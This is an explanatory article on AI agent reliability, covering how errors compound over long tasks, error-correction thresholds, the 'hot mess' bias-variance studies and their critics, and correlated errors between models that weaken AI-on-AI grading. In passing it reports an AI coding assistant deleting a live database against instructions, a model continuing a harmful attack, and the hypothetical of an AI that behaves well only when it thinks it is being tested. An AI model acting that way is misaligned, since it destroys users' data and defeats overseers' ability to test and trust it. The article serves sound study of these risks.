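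The time horizons of the best agents are now very uncertain. METR warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with the task suite it used until this autumn, and Cotra gives a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. METR (2026) had measured how long people took on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that counting people's failed attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47% but barely changes the doubling time. METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in November, but the full title of its update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

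### One simple step, many times over

Sinha and colleagues avoided comparing different tasks by making one simple task longer. They gave language models a list of words, each paired with a number. In each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The model needed no plan or outside knowledge, so any failure was a mistake in carrying out the steps.

All but the smallest models got the first step right almost every time, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error. Its accuracy started well above the constant rate of about 95.5% per step that would produce this result, then fell as it went on. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, although they had hardly any room to improve on a single step.

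To find out why accuracy fell, the researchers edited the record of the model's earlier answers. With an error-free record, the largest models were still almost perfect at turn 100. The more errors the record contained, the more new errors the models made, and making the models larger did not remove this effect. It may occur because models learn to continue text in the most likely way, and another mistake is a likely continuation of a record full of mistakes.

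Training models to reason before they answer did stop earlier errors from lowering later accuracy. Qwen3 models with this training were just as accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. These results suggest that the risk of error rises during a task for some models, but that developers can fix this.

Sinha and colleagues also measured how many steps a model could complete in a single reply with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 completed 2,176 and Claude 4 Sonnet 432. If errors were independent, GPT-5 would make about one error in 10,000 steps and Sonnet one in 2,000, so the two would look almost identical on a test of single steps. But the models were only adding up numbers, which is far simpler than real work, where an agent has many possible actions and may not know which one is correct.

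### Catching errors before they spread

So far, we have assumed that a single error ruins the whole job. Long jobs become much safer if the agent can notice and undo errors. Suppose an agent gets 99% of steps right on a job of 1,000 steps. If it discovers errors only at the end and then starts again, it will need about 23,000 attempts on average, or 23 million steps. If it notices each error immediately and repeats only that step, it will need about 1,010 steps on average.

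Real checks miss some errors. A check that catches 90% of them cuts the error rate from 1% to about 0.1% per step, which raises the chance of completing 100 steps from 37% to 90%. A second check that catches 90% of the remaining errors raises it to 99%. Each added check removes another 90% of the remaining errors, provided it doesn't tend to miss the same errors as the earlier ones.

Checking and repairing can also introduce new errors, so error correction works only if the original error rate is low enough. *Increasingly bizarre typos?* credits John von Neumann with proving that such a threshold exists for ordinary computers, and Ben-Or and Aharonov with proving it for quantum computers. In a simplified example, a corrected component fails only if two of its parts fail together, and 100 pairs could cause this. If each part has an error rate of p, the component's error rate is roughly 100p².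 The same calculation applies when corrected components are used as the parts of larger ones.

| Rounds of correction | Parts that fail 0.1% of the time | Parts that fail 2% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.1% | 2% |
| One | 0.01% | 4% |
| Two | 0.0001% | 16% |

In this example, each round makes failures much rarer below a threshold of 1% and more common above it. A small gain in accuracy that takes an agent across such a threshold could therefore make it far more dependable.

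Nobody has measured a threshold like this for AI agents, but people seem to recover from errors better than agents do. METR's human testers had about a 50% success rate on tasks of an hour and a half, and were still above 20% at 12 hours. With a constant hazard rate, their success rate at 12 hours would have been 0.4%. (Ord's paper gives 6.25%, but 12 hours is eight half-lives.) Ord suggests that people may be better at correcting failed steps, although pooling testers of different ability would also slow the decline. Kwa and colleagues found that newer AI models adapted to their mistakes much more often than GPT-4, which tended to repeat actions that didn't work.

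Sinha and colleagues found that past errors still led to new ones even when they prompted models to verify their own answers. Removing the earlier answers from the record worked better.

Some errors can't be undone even after the agent notices them. Rabanser and colleagues mention that Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database despite instructions not to. A backup, or a rule that a person must approve deletions, would protect against such a loss even if the agent's error rate stayed the same.

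Errors are also harder to catch when nobody can test the result automatically. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and that its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, so a model checking this kind of work would probably miss more errors than a capable person would.

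## Do the errors that remain become random or systematic?

The errors that remain can become more random in one way and more systematic in another. On tasks that need long reasoning, more of AI models' error comes from variation between attempts, and making a model larger doesn't reliably reduce that share. But when two capable models both get a question wrong, they choose the same wrong answer more often than two weaker models do.

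A random error here is one that may disappear if the agent tries again, and a systematic error is one that keeps coming back. If a model's answers vary, a user can ask five times and take the most common answer, but asking again mostly repeats a systematic error.

### The hot mess hypothesis

In 2023 the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed that more intelligent agents behave less coherently, meaning that one consistent set of goals explains less of what they do. He called this the hot mess theory of intelligence. He was questioning a common picture of dangerous AI as a very intelligent machine that pursues a single wrong goal with total consistency. He pointed out that people seem to be the smartest creatures on the planet, yet they change their goals and sabotage their own plans.

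Sohl-Dickstein tested the idea with a small survey. Four people drew up lists of AI models, non-human organisms, well-known humans and human institutions, 60 entities in all. Five people ranked the entities by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. He didn't tell them the hypothesis. Among living creatures, organisations and AI models alike, entities ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence.

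This is weak evidence about behaviour, because the survey recorded opinions. The raters mostly agreed about intelligence but disagreed widely about coherence, perhaps because they understood the question differently. The question covered both how well a single fixed goal explains the entity's behaviour and how far the entity avoids undermining itself. A well-run company with 50 unrelated products might rank low on the first and high on the second. Sohl-Dickstein also suggested that raters may understand fewer of a crow's actions than a sea anemone's, and mistake what they don't understand for incoherence.

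Even if the hypothesis is true, smarter agents may still get more done. Sohl-Dickstein suggested that an agent's effective capability is roughly its total capability multiplied by the share it applies coherently. An agent with 100 units of capability that applies half of them coherently would have 50 effective units, compared with 9 for an agent that has 10 units and applies 90% of them.

### Splitting error into bias and variance

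Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced the opinions with measurements. (Sohl-Dickstein was one of the researchers.) They gave AI models the same question many times and split the error into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance is how widely its answers scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is variance divided by error, and it runs from 0, when the model fails the same way every time, to 1, when its failures are random.

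Suppose a question has three options and A is correct. We can write the answer A as (1, 0, 0) and B as (0, 1, 0), and measure error as squared distance. A right answer has an error of 0 and a wrong one 1² + 1², or 2. A model that answers A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time has an average error of 0.2 × 2, or 0.4. Its average answer is (0.8, 0.2, 0), so its squared bias is 0.2² + 0.2², or 0.08. The remaining 0.32 is variance, so the model's error-incoherence is 0.32/0.4, or 0.8.

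| How often the model answers A, B and C | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80%, 20%, 0% | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.80 |
| 20%, 80%, 0% | 1.60 | 1.28 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| 0%, 100%, 0% | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 33%, 33%, 33% | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.50 |

The first two models scatter by the same amount, but the first has four times the error-incoherence because its total error is smaller. If a model's answers to a question vary only between the right answer and one wrong answer, its error-incoherence on that question equals its chance of being right, so high error-incoherence can simply mean that the model is usually right.

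For most of their multiple-choice results, Hägele and colleagues used a version of this calculation with logarithms of probabilities. They report that the squared version gave the same overall pattern.

### Longer reasoning and more scatter

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 models, all current in mid-2025. The tasks were multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, real software bugs, and questions about safety, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. They collected at least 30 attempts per question, which was enough for stable averages over a whole set of questions but not necessarily for any single question.

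The models' error-incoherence rose as they reasoned longer or took more actions. This held for every model and kind of task, with a few exceptions on particular sets of safety questions. In an example chosen for its high variance, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers on almost every attempt at a question about being disconnected.

This result doesn't follow from harder tasks bringing more mistakes, though one reader of the paper thought it obviously did. A hard question could just as easily lead a model to the same wrong answer every time. The way error-incoherence is calculated doesn't explain the result either, because models were less accurate on the questions that took longer, and lower accuracy tends to lower error-incoherence.

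Hägele and colleagues also split the attempts at each question into a shorter half and a longer half, to separate the effect of reasoning length from that of difficulty. Accuracy was about the same in both, but the longer half had clearly higher error-incoherence. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* offers an explanation unrelated to the models. A long argument can justify more of the options than a short one, which may be able to justify only one or two.

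When the researchers told the models to reason for longer, error-incoherence fell slightly for all of them except Sonnet 4. Long reasoning therefore probably doesn't cause most of the scatter. Instead, a model that is unsure may both reason for longer and change its answer more often. Either way, users can treat unusually long reasoning as a sign that a second attempt could give a different answer.

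### Larger models

The effect of model size was less clear. Hägele and colleagues compared Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They grouped general-knowledge questions by how long the largest model reasoned about them. Accuracy rose with size in every group. Error-incoherence fell with size on the easy questions, but on the hardest it stayed flat or rose, though those results were noisy. Bias fell at similar rates in all the groups, while variance fell much more slowly on the hard questions. Google's Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern, but in Meta's Llama 3 models, error-incoherence did not rise with size on the hardest general-knowledge questions.

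The researchers also trained small models, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step to the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. Each model then took 2,048 steps on its own from each of 4,096 starting points. Here bias is how far the average end point is from the bottom, and variance is how widely the end points scatter. Bias fell much faster than variance as the models grew. Hägele and colleagues conclude that larger models learn the right objective faster than they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps.

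That conclusion is hard to extend to AI systems with bad goals. The smaller models were biased because they couldn't follow the correct path and got stuck partway. Their bias fell when they became more able, but that is little evidence about what happens to errors caused by bad goals.

Hägele and colleagues give two general reasons to expect random errors. First, small random errors build up over a long task unless something corrects them. Second, only a tiny fraction of the ways a complex system could behave amount to pursuing one fixed goal, and ensuring that a model does so gets harder as its range of possible actions grows. The first reason is convincing. A critic pointed out that the second also applies to writing grammatical English, which models learned to do. Sohl-Dickstein agreed, and replied that developers have to work hard for almost every useful property. But then the argument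 doesn't show whether it will be harder to train a model to pursue a goal reliably than to give it the right goal.

### Averaging several attempts

Averaging reduces random error but leaves systematic error alone. If the attempts are independent, the error of an average of *n* attempts is

$$\text{error of the average} = \text{bias}^2 + \frac{\text{variance}}{n}$$

Averaging 32 attempts cuts the error from 0.40 to 0.09 for the model in the first row of the table above, but only from 1.60 to 1.29 for the model in the second row.

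Hägele and colleagues checked this with o4-mini by collecting 320 attempts at each science question and averaging them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, and bias didn't change.

Most users want a single answer, so they would take a majority vote instead of an average. Over five attempts, voting raises the first model's chance of being right from 80% to 94%, but lowers the second's from 20% to 6%. Voting helps only on questions where the model's most common answer is right, and a user who doesn't know the answer can't always tell which questions those are. It is also of little use for irreversible actions, such as sending a payment.

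### What the critics objected to

In the LessWrong post *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, RobertM imagines a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. It hardly ever fails, but its error-incoherence is almost 1. A broken program that always gives the same answer counts as highly coherent, and RobertM says a rock does too. Sohl-Dickstein accepted the point about the broken program but said a rock has no score until someone gives it a target. He thinks the nearly perfect model would be much better to have, because any wrong goal it pursued would differ between copies and over time.

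That reassurance depends on the tests catching the errors that matter. Suppose an AI behaves well whenever it thinks someone is testing it, and follows its own aims otherwise. A criticism in the post is that the paper more or less rules out such systems by assumption. Sohl-Dickstein replied that they would show up as bias, since they would consistently bring about an outcome we don't want. But that bias would appear only once they acted on those aims. Until then, the tests would record only ordinary slips, which could easily be random.

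The two sides also disagree about the effect of model size. According to the post, coherence stayed the same or increased with size in most of the experiments. In Gemma 3, for example, error-incoherence fell with size in four of the five groups of questions. Sohl-Dickstein answered that the conclusion depends on how one weighs the experiments, since error-incoherence clearly rose with intelligence in two of the three settings. But those two were the opinion survey and the tiny models trained on the bowl-shaped surface. The results from real language models deserve more weight, and they are mixed.

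The most damaging objection is to the word "incoherence". The paper uses it for the share of a model's error that varies between attempts, but readers naturally take it to mean that the model is confused or has no stable goals. One commenter compared this to a mistake described in a 1976 essay, in which AI researchers name a technical quantity after a human trait and then announce discoveries about the trait. Another pointed out that random play is sometimes best, so an ideal rock-paper-scissors player, whose moves are unpredictable, could score as highly incoherent. The point about random play doesn't affect the multiple-choice results, where each question has one right answer, but it limits where the measure can be used.

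One of the paper's authors conceded in the comments that the term had caused a lot of confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as more precise. The author also agreed that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for AI safety. Sohl-Dickstein apologised for the accompanying blog post, which the team had written hastily. The revised versions call the measure "error incoherence", and the blog post now describes the measure's relationship with intelligence as inconsistent. Sohl-Dickstein still defends the finding about longer tasks, which he calls extremely robust.

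In their revised blog post, Hägele and colleagues still treat the results as some evidence that future AI failures will look more like industrial accidents than the pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. Their example is an AI that means to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry. A commenter who defended the paper gave the best argument for this, which is that a very capable system with a wrong goal would know the best way to pursue it and so should fail in much the same way each time. Frequent random failures are therefore evidence against such a system. But the same commenter thought it fair to call the evidence about much more capable AI "extremely weak".

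Some serious failures are already systematic. Claude Mythos 5 continued its attack in all 25 runs, even after the investigators supplied every fact showing that the attack would harm a real person. Hägele and colleagues themselves expect systematic errors to dominate when developers train a model towards a badly chosen objective. A better model gets closer to its training objective, which reduces its variance and the part of its bias that comes from missing that objective, but the gap between that objective and what the developers wanted stays the same.

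### Larger models waver less

Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed the data from the hot mess paper in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*. They first ran the original paper's scoring program on invented answers to a question with three options. A model that was right 8 times out of 9 scored 1.000, the highest possible error-incoherence, while one that gave the same wrong answer 8 times out of 9 scored 0.125.

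The first score is even higher than the 0.89 that the squared version would give because it uses logarithms. When each attempt is a single letter, the logarithmic average puts nearly all its weight on the model's most common answer. If that answer is right, the bias is almost zero and every error counts as variance. Over a set of questions, error-incoherence is then roughly the number of answers that differ from the model's usual answer, divided by the number of wrong answers.

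Graham and colleagues then tried four other measures, including how often two attempts at the same question disagree and how often a model misses a question it usually gets right. On the hardest fifth of the general-knowledge questions, all four measures were lower for the largest model than for the smallest in the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families. The same was true of the science questions.

A model can waver less and still have a larger share of random errors. Here is an invented example with 100 questions:

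| | Smaller model | Larger model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Questions it always gets right | 45 | 86 |
| Questions it always gets wrong in the same way | 30 | 4 |
| Questions it gets right 60% of the time | 25 | 10 |
| Average number of errors | 40 | 8 |
| Share of errors that come from wavering | 25% | 50% |

The larger model gives inconsistent answers to fewer than half as many questions as the smaller one. The random share of its errors doubles only because its systematic errors have fallen even faster. The total, which fell from 40 to 8, is what matters when deciding whether to trust a single answer. The random share is more useful for deciding how to deal with the remaining errors.

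A model may also change its answer because the question is ambiguous or because it has no preference, not because it is confused. Graham and colleagues describe an experiment in which models made varying choices when they had to choose between saving people from different countries. When other researchers added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it every time.

Graham and colleagues therefore wrote 175 clear questions with high stakes or an obviously good answer, such as whether it is fine to drive after four beers. They asked each model every question 20 times. Another AI model then grouped the answers into positions, treating two positions as different only if no agent could sincerely hold both. Sixteen standard models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged the equivalent of 1.06 positions per question, so they almost never contradicted themselves.

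Models with narrow extra training were much less consistent. A version of GPT-4.1 trained to write insecure code averaged the equivalent of about 2.4 positions and gave five incompatible accounts of who it was. It had also become worse at school mathematics, so lost ability may explain part of the inconsistency. But another version, trained on harmless-looking facts that together matched Hitler's biography, became less consistent while keeping its mathematical ability. It was as likely to bring up Hitler when a user asked "Who am I?" as when asked "Who are you?" Consistency therefore depends on a model's training as well as its ability.

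### Different meanings of coherence

Much of the argument came from people using one word for several properties, as *From drift to hot mess failures* points out. It adopts the narrower label the paper's author had suggested. The properties needn't change together as ability grows.

| Property | Example of a failure | Evidence on more capable AI models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Giving compatible answers each time | Advising a patient to call an ambulance, then on the next attempt to wait | Larger models waver less |
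| Making the same errors each time (low error-incoherence) | Missing a question in a different way on each attempt | Mixed results for size, but more scatter with longer reasoning |
| Making related errors within one attempt | Two unrelated slips in the same calculation | Hägele and colleagues didn't study this |
| Having one consistent set of goals | Preferring A to B, but B to an improved version of A | Disputed |
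| Having parts that work together | Repeatedly making and abandoning the same commitment | Mostly opinion, including the 2023 survey |
| Staying on course through a long task | Forgetting the original request halfway through | Models can complete much longer tasks than before |

The fourth property, on which Graham and colleagues summarise the research, is closest to what people fear in an AI with a wrong goal. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues gave models thousands of choices between two options, and found that a single scale of values fitted the choices better as models grew. Ajayi and colleagues later found that models at every level of capability often preferred A to B but didn't prefer an improved A to B. Yujun Zhou and Christopher Ackerman found that models' stated preferences don't predict what they do on real tasks. So larger models look more consistent when choosing between options,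 but it isn't clear that they have stable goals that guide their actions.

An agent can also become more capable while its parts work together less well. One commenter thought that Google is less coherent now than when it had fewer than ten employees, although it can do far more. Another suggested that an intelligent agent may knowingly tolerate some internal conflict, because fixing it would take effort it could put toward its goals. Both ideas are plausible, and neither implies that the agent will fail more often at a given task.

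*The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that at least three kinds of failure contribute to error-incoherence, with different causes and remedies.

### When different models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared different models with each other, looking only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong. On a leaderboard of 71 models with four-option questions, the pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. If they had picked at random among the wrong options, they would have agreed a third of the time. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance.

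More accurate models agreed more often, even when they came from different companies. On the first leaderboard, Kim and colleagues' estimates imply that two models from different companies agree about 60% of the time if both have average accuracy, and about 74% of the time if both are one standard deviation above average. On the second leaderboard, the same increase in accuracy adds only about 5 percentage points.

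Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached the same conclusion from 130 models with a different measure:

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{expected agreement}}{1 - \text{expected agreement}}$$

Expected agreement is how often two unrelated models with the same accuracies would agree. For two models that each get 90% of four-option questions right, it is about 81%, nearly all on right answers. If they actually agree on 91% of the questions, their similarity is about 0.5. The full measure also uses the probability that each model assigns to every option. Goel and colleagues found that similarity rose as models became more capable.

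One possible reason is that capable models no longer make careless errors on easy questions. The questions they still miss may mostly be ones with a very tempting wrong option or an incorrect answer key. Two models could then agree more without reasoning more alike. Neither measure rules this out, because neither adjusts for how tempting each wrong option is. Shared training material could also contribute, and Kim and colleagues found more agreement between models with the same developer or underlying design.

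### How both findings can be true

Different models can tend to make the same errors even when each model's errors vary between attempts. Suppose a question has one tempting wrong option, and two models each choose the right answer 60% of the time, the tempting option 35% of the time, and the other two options 2.5% of the time each. Each model often changes its answer, and its error-incoherence is about 0.65 by the squared version, so most of its error is random. But when both models are wrong, they choose the same wrong answer 77% of the time.

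Repeated attempts by one model would help on this question, because the right answer is the most common one. Neither more attempts nor more models would help on a question where every model most often picks the tempting wrong option. If three models each get 10% of questions wrong, a majority vote is wrong at most 2.8% of the time when their errors are independent, but 10% of the time when they all give the same wrong answers to the same questions.

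Shared errors also make AI models less reliable at checking one another. A model that grades without an answer key will mark a wrong answer as right if it would have made the same mistake. In one comparison by Goel and colleagues, a large Qwen model accepted 71% of the answers from a smaller Qwen model and 67% of those from a Llama model, even though the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%).

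Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which 20 firms each used a randomly chosen language model to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of the applicants got no interviews, compared with about 0.3% if the rankings had been random and unrelated. Some of those applicants were presumably poor matches for the job whom good recruiters would also have rejected. But when one model wrongly rejects an applicant, the next model is also more likely to reject them.
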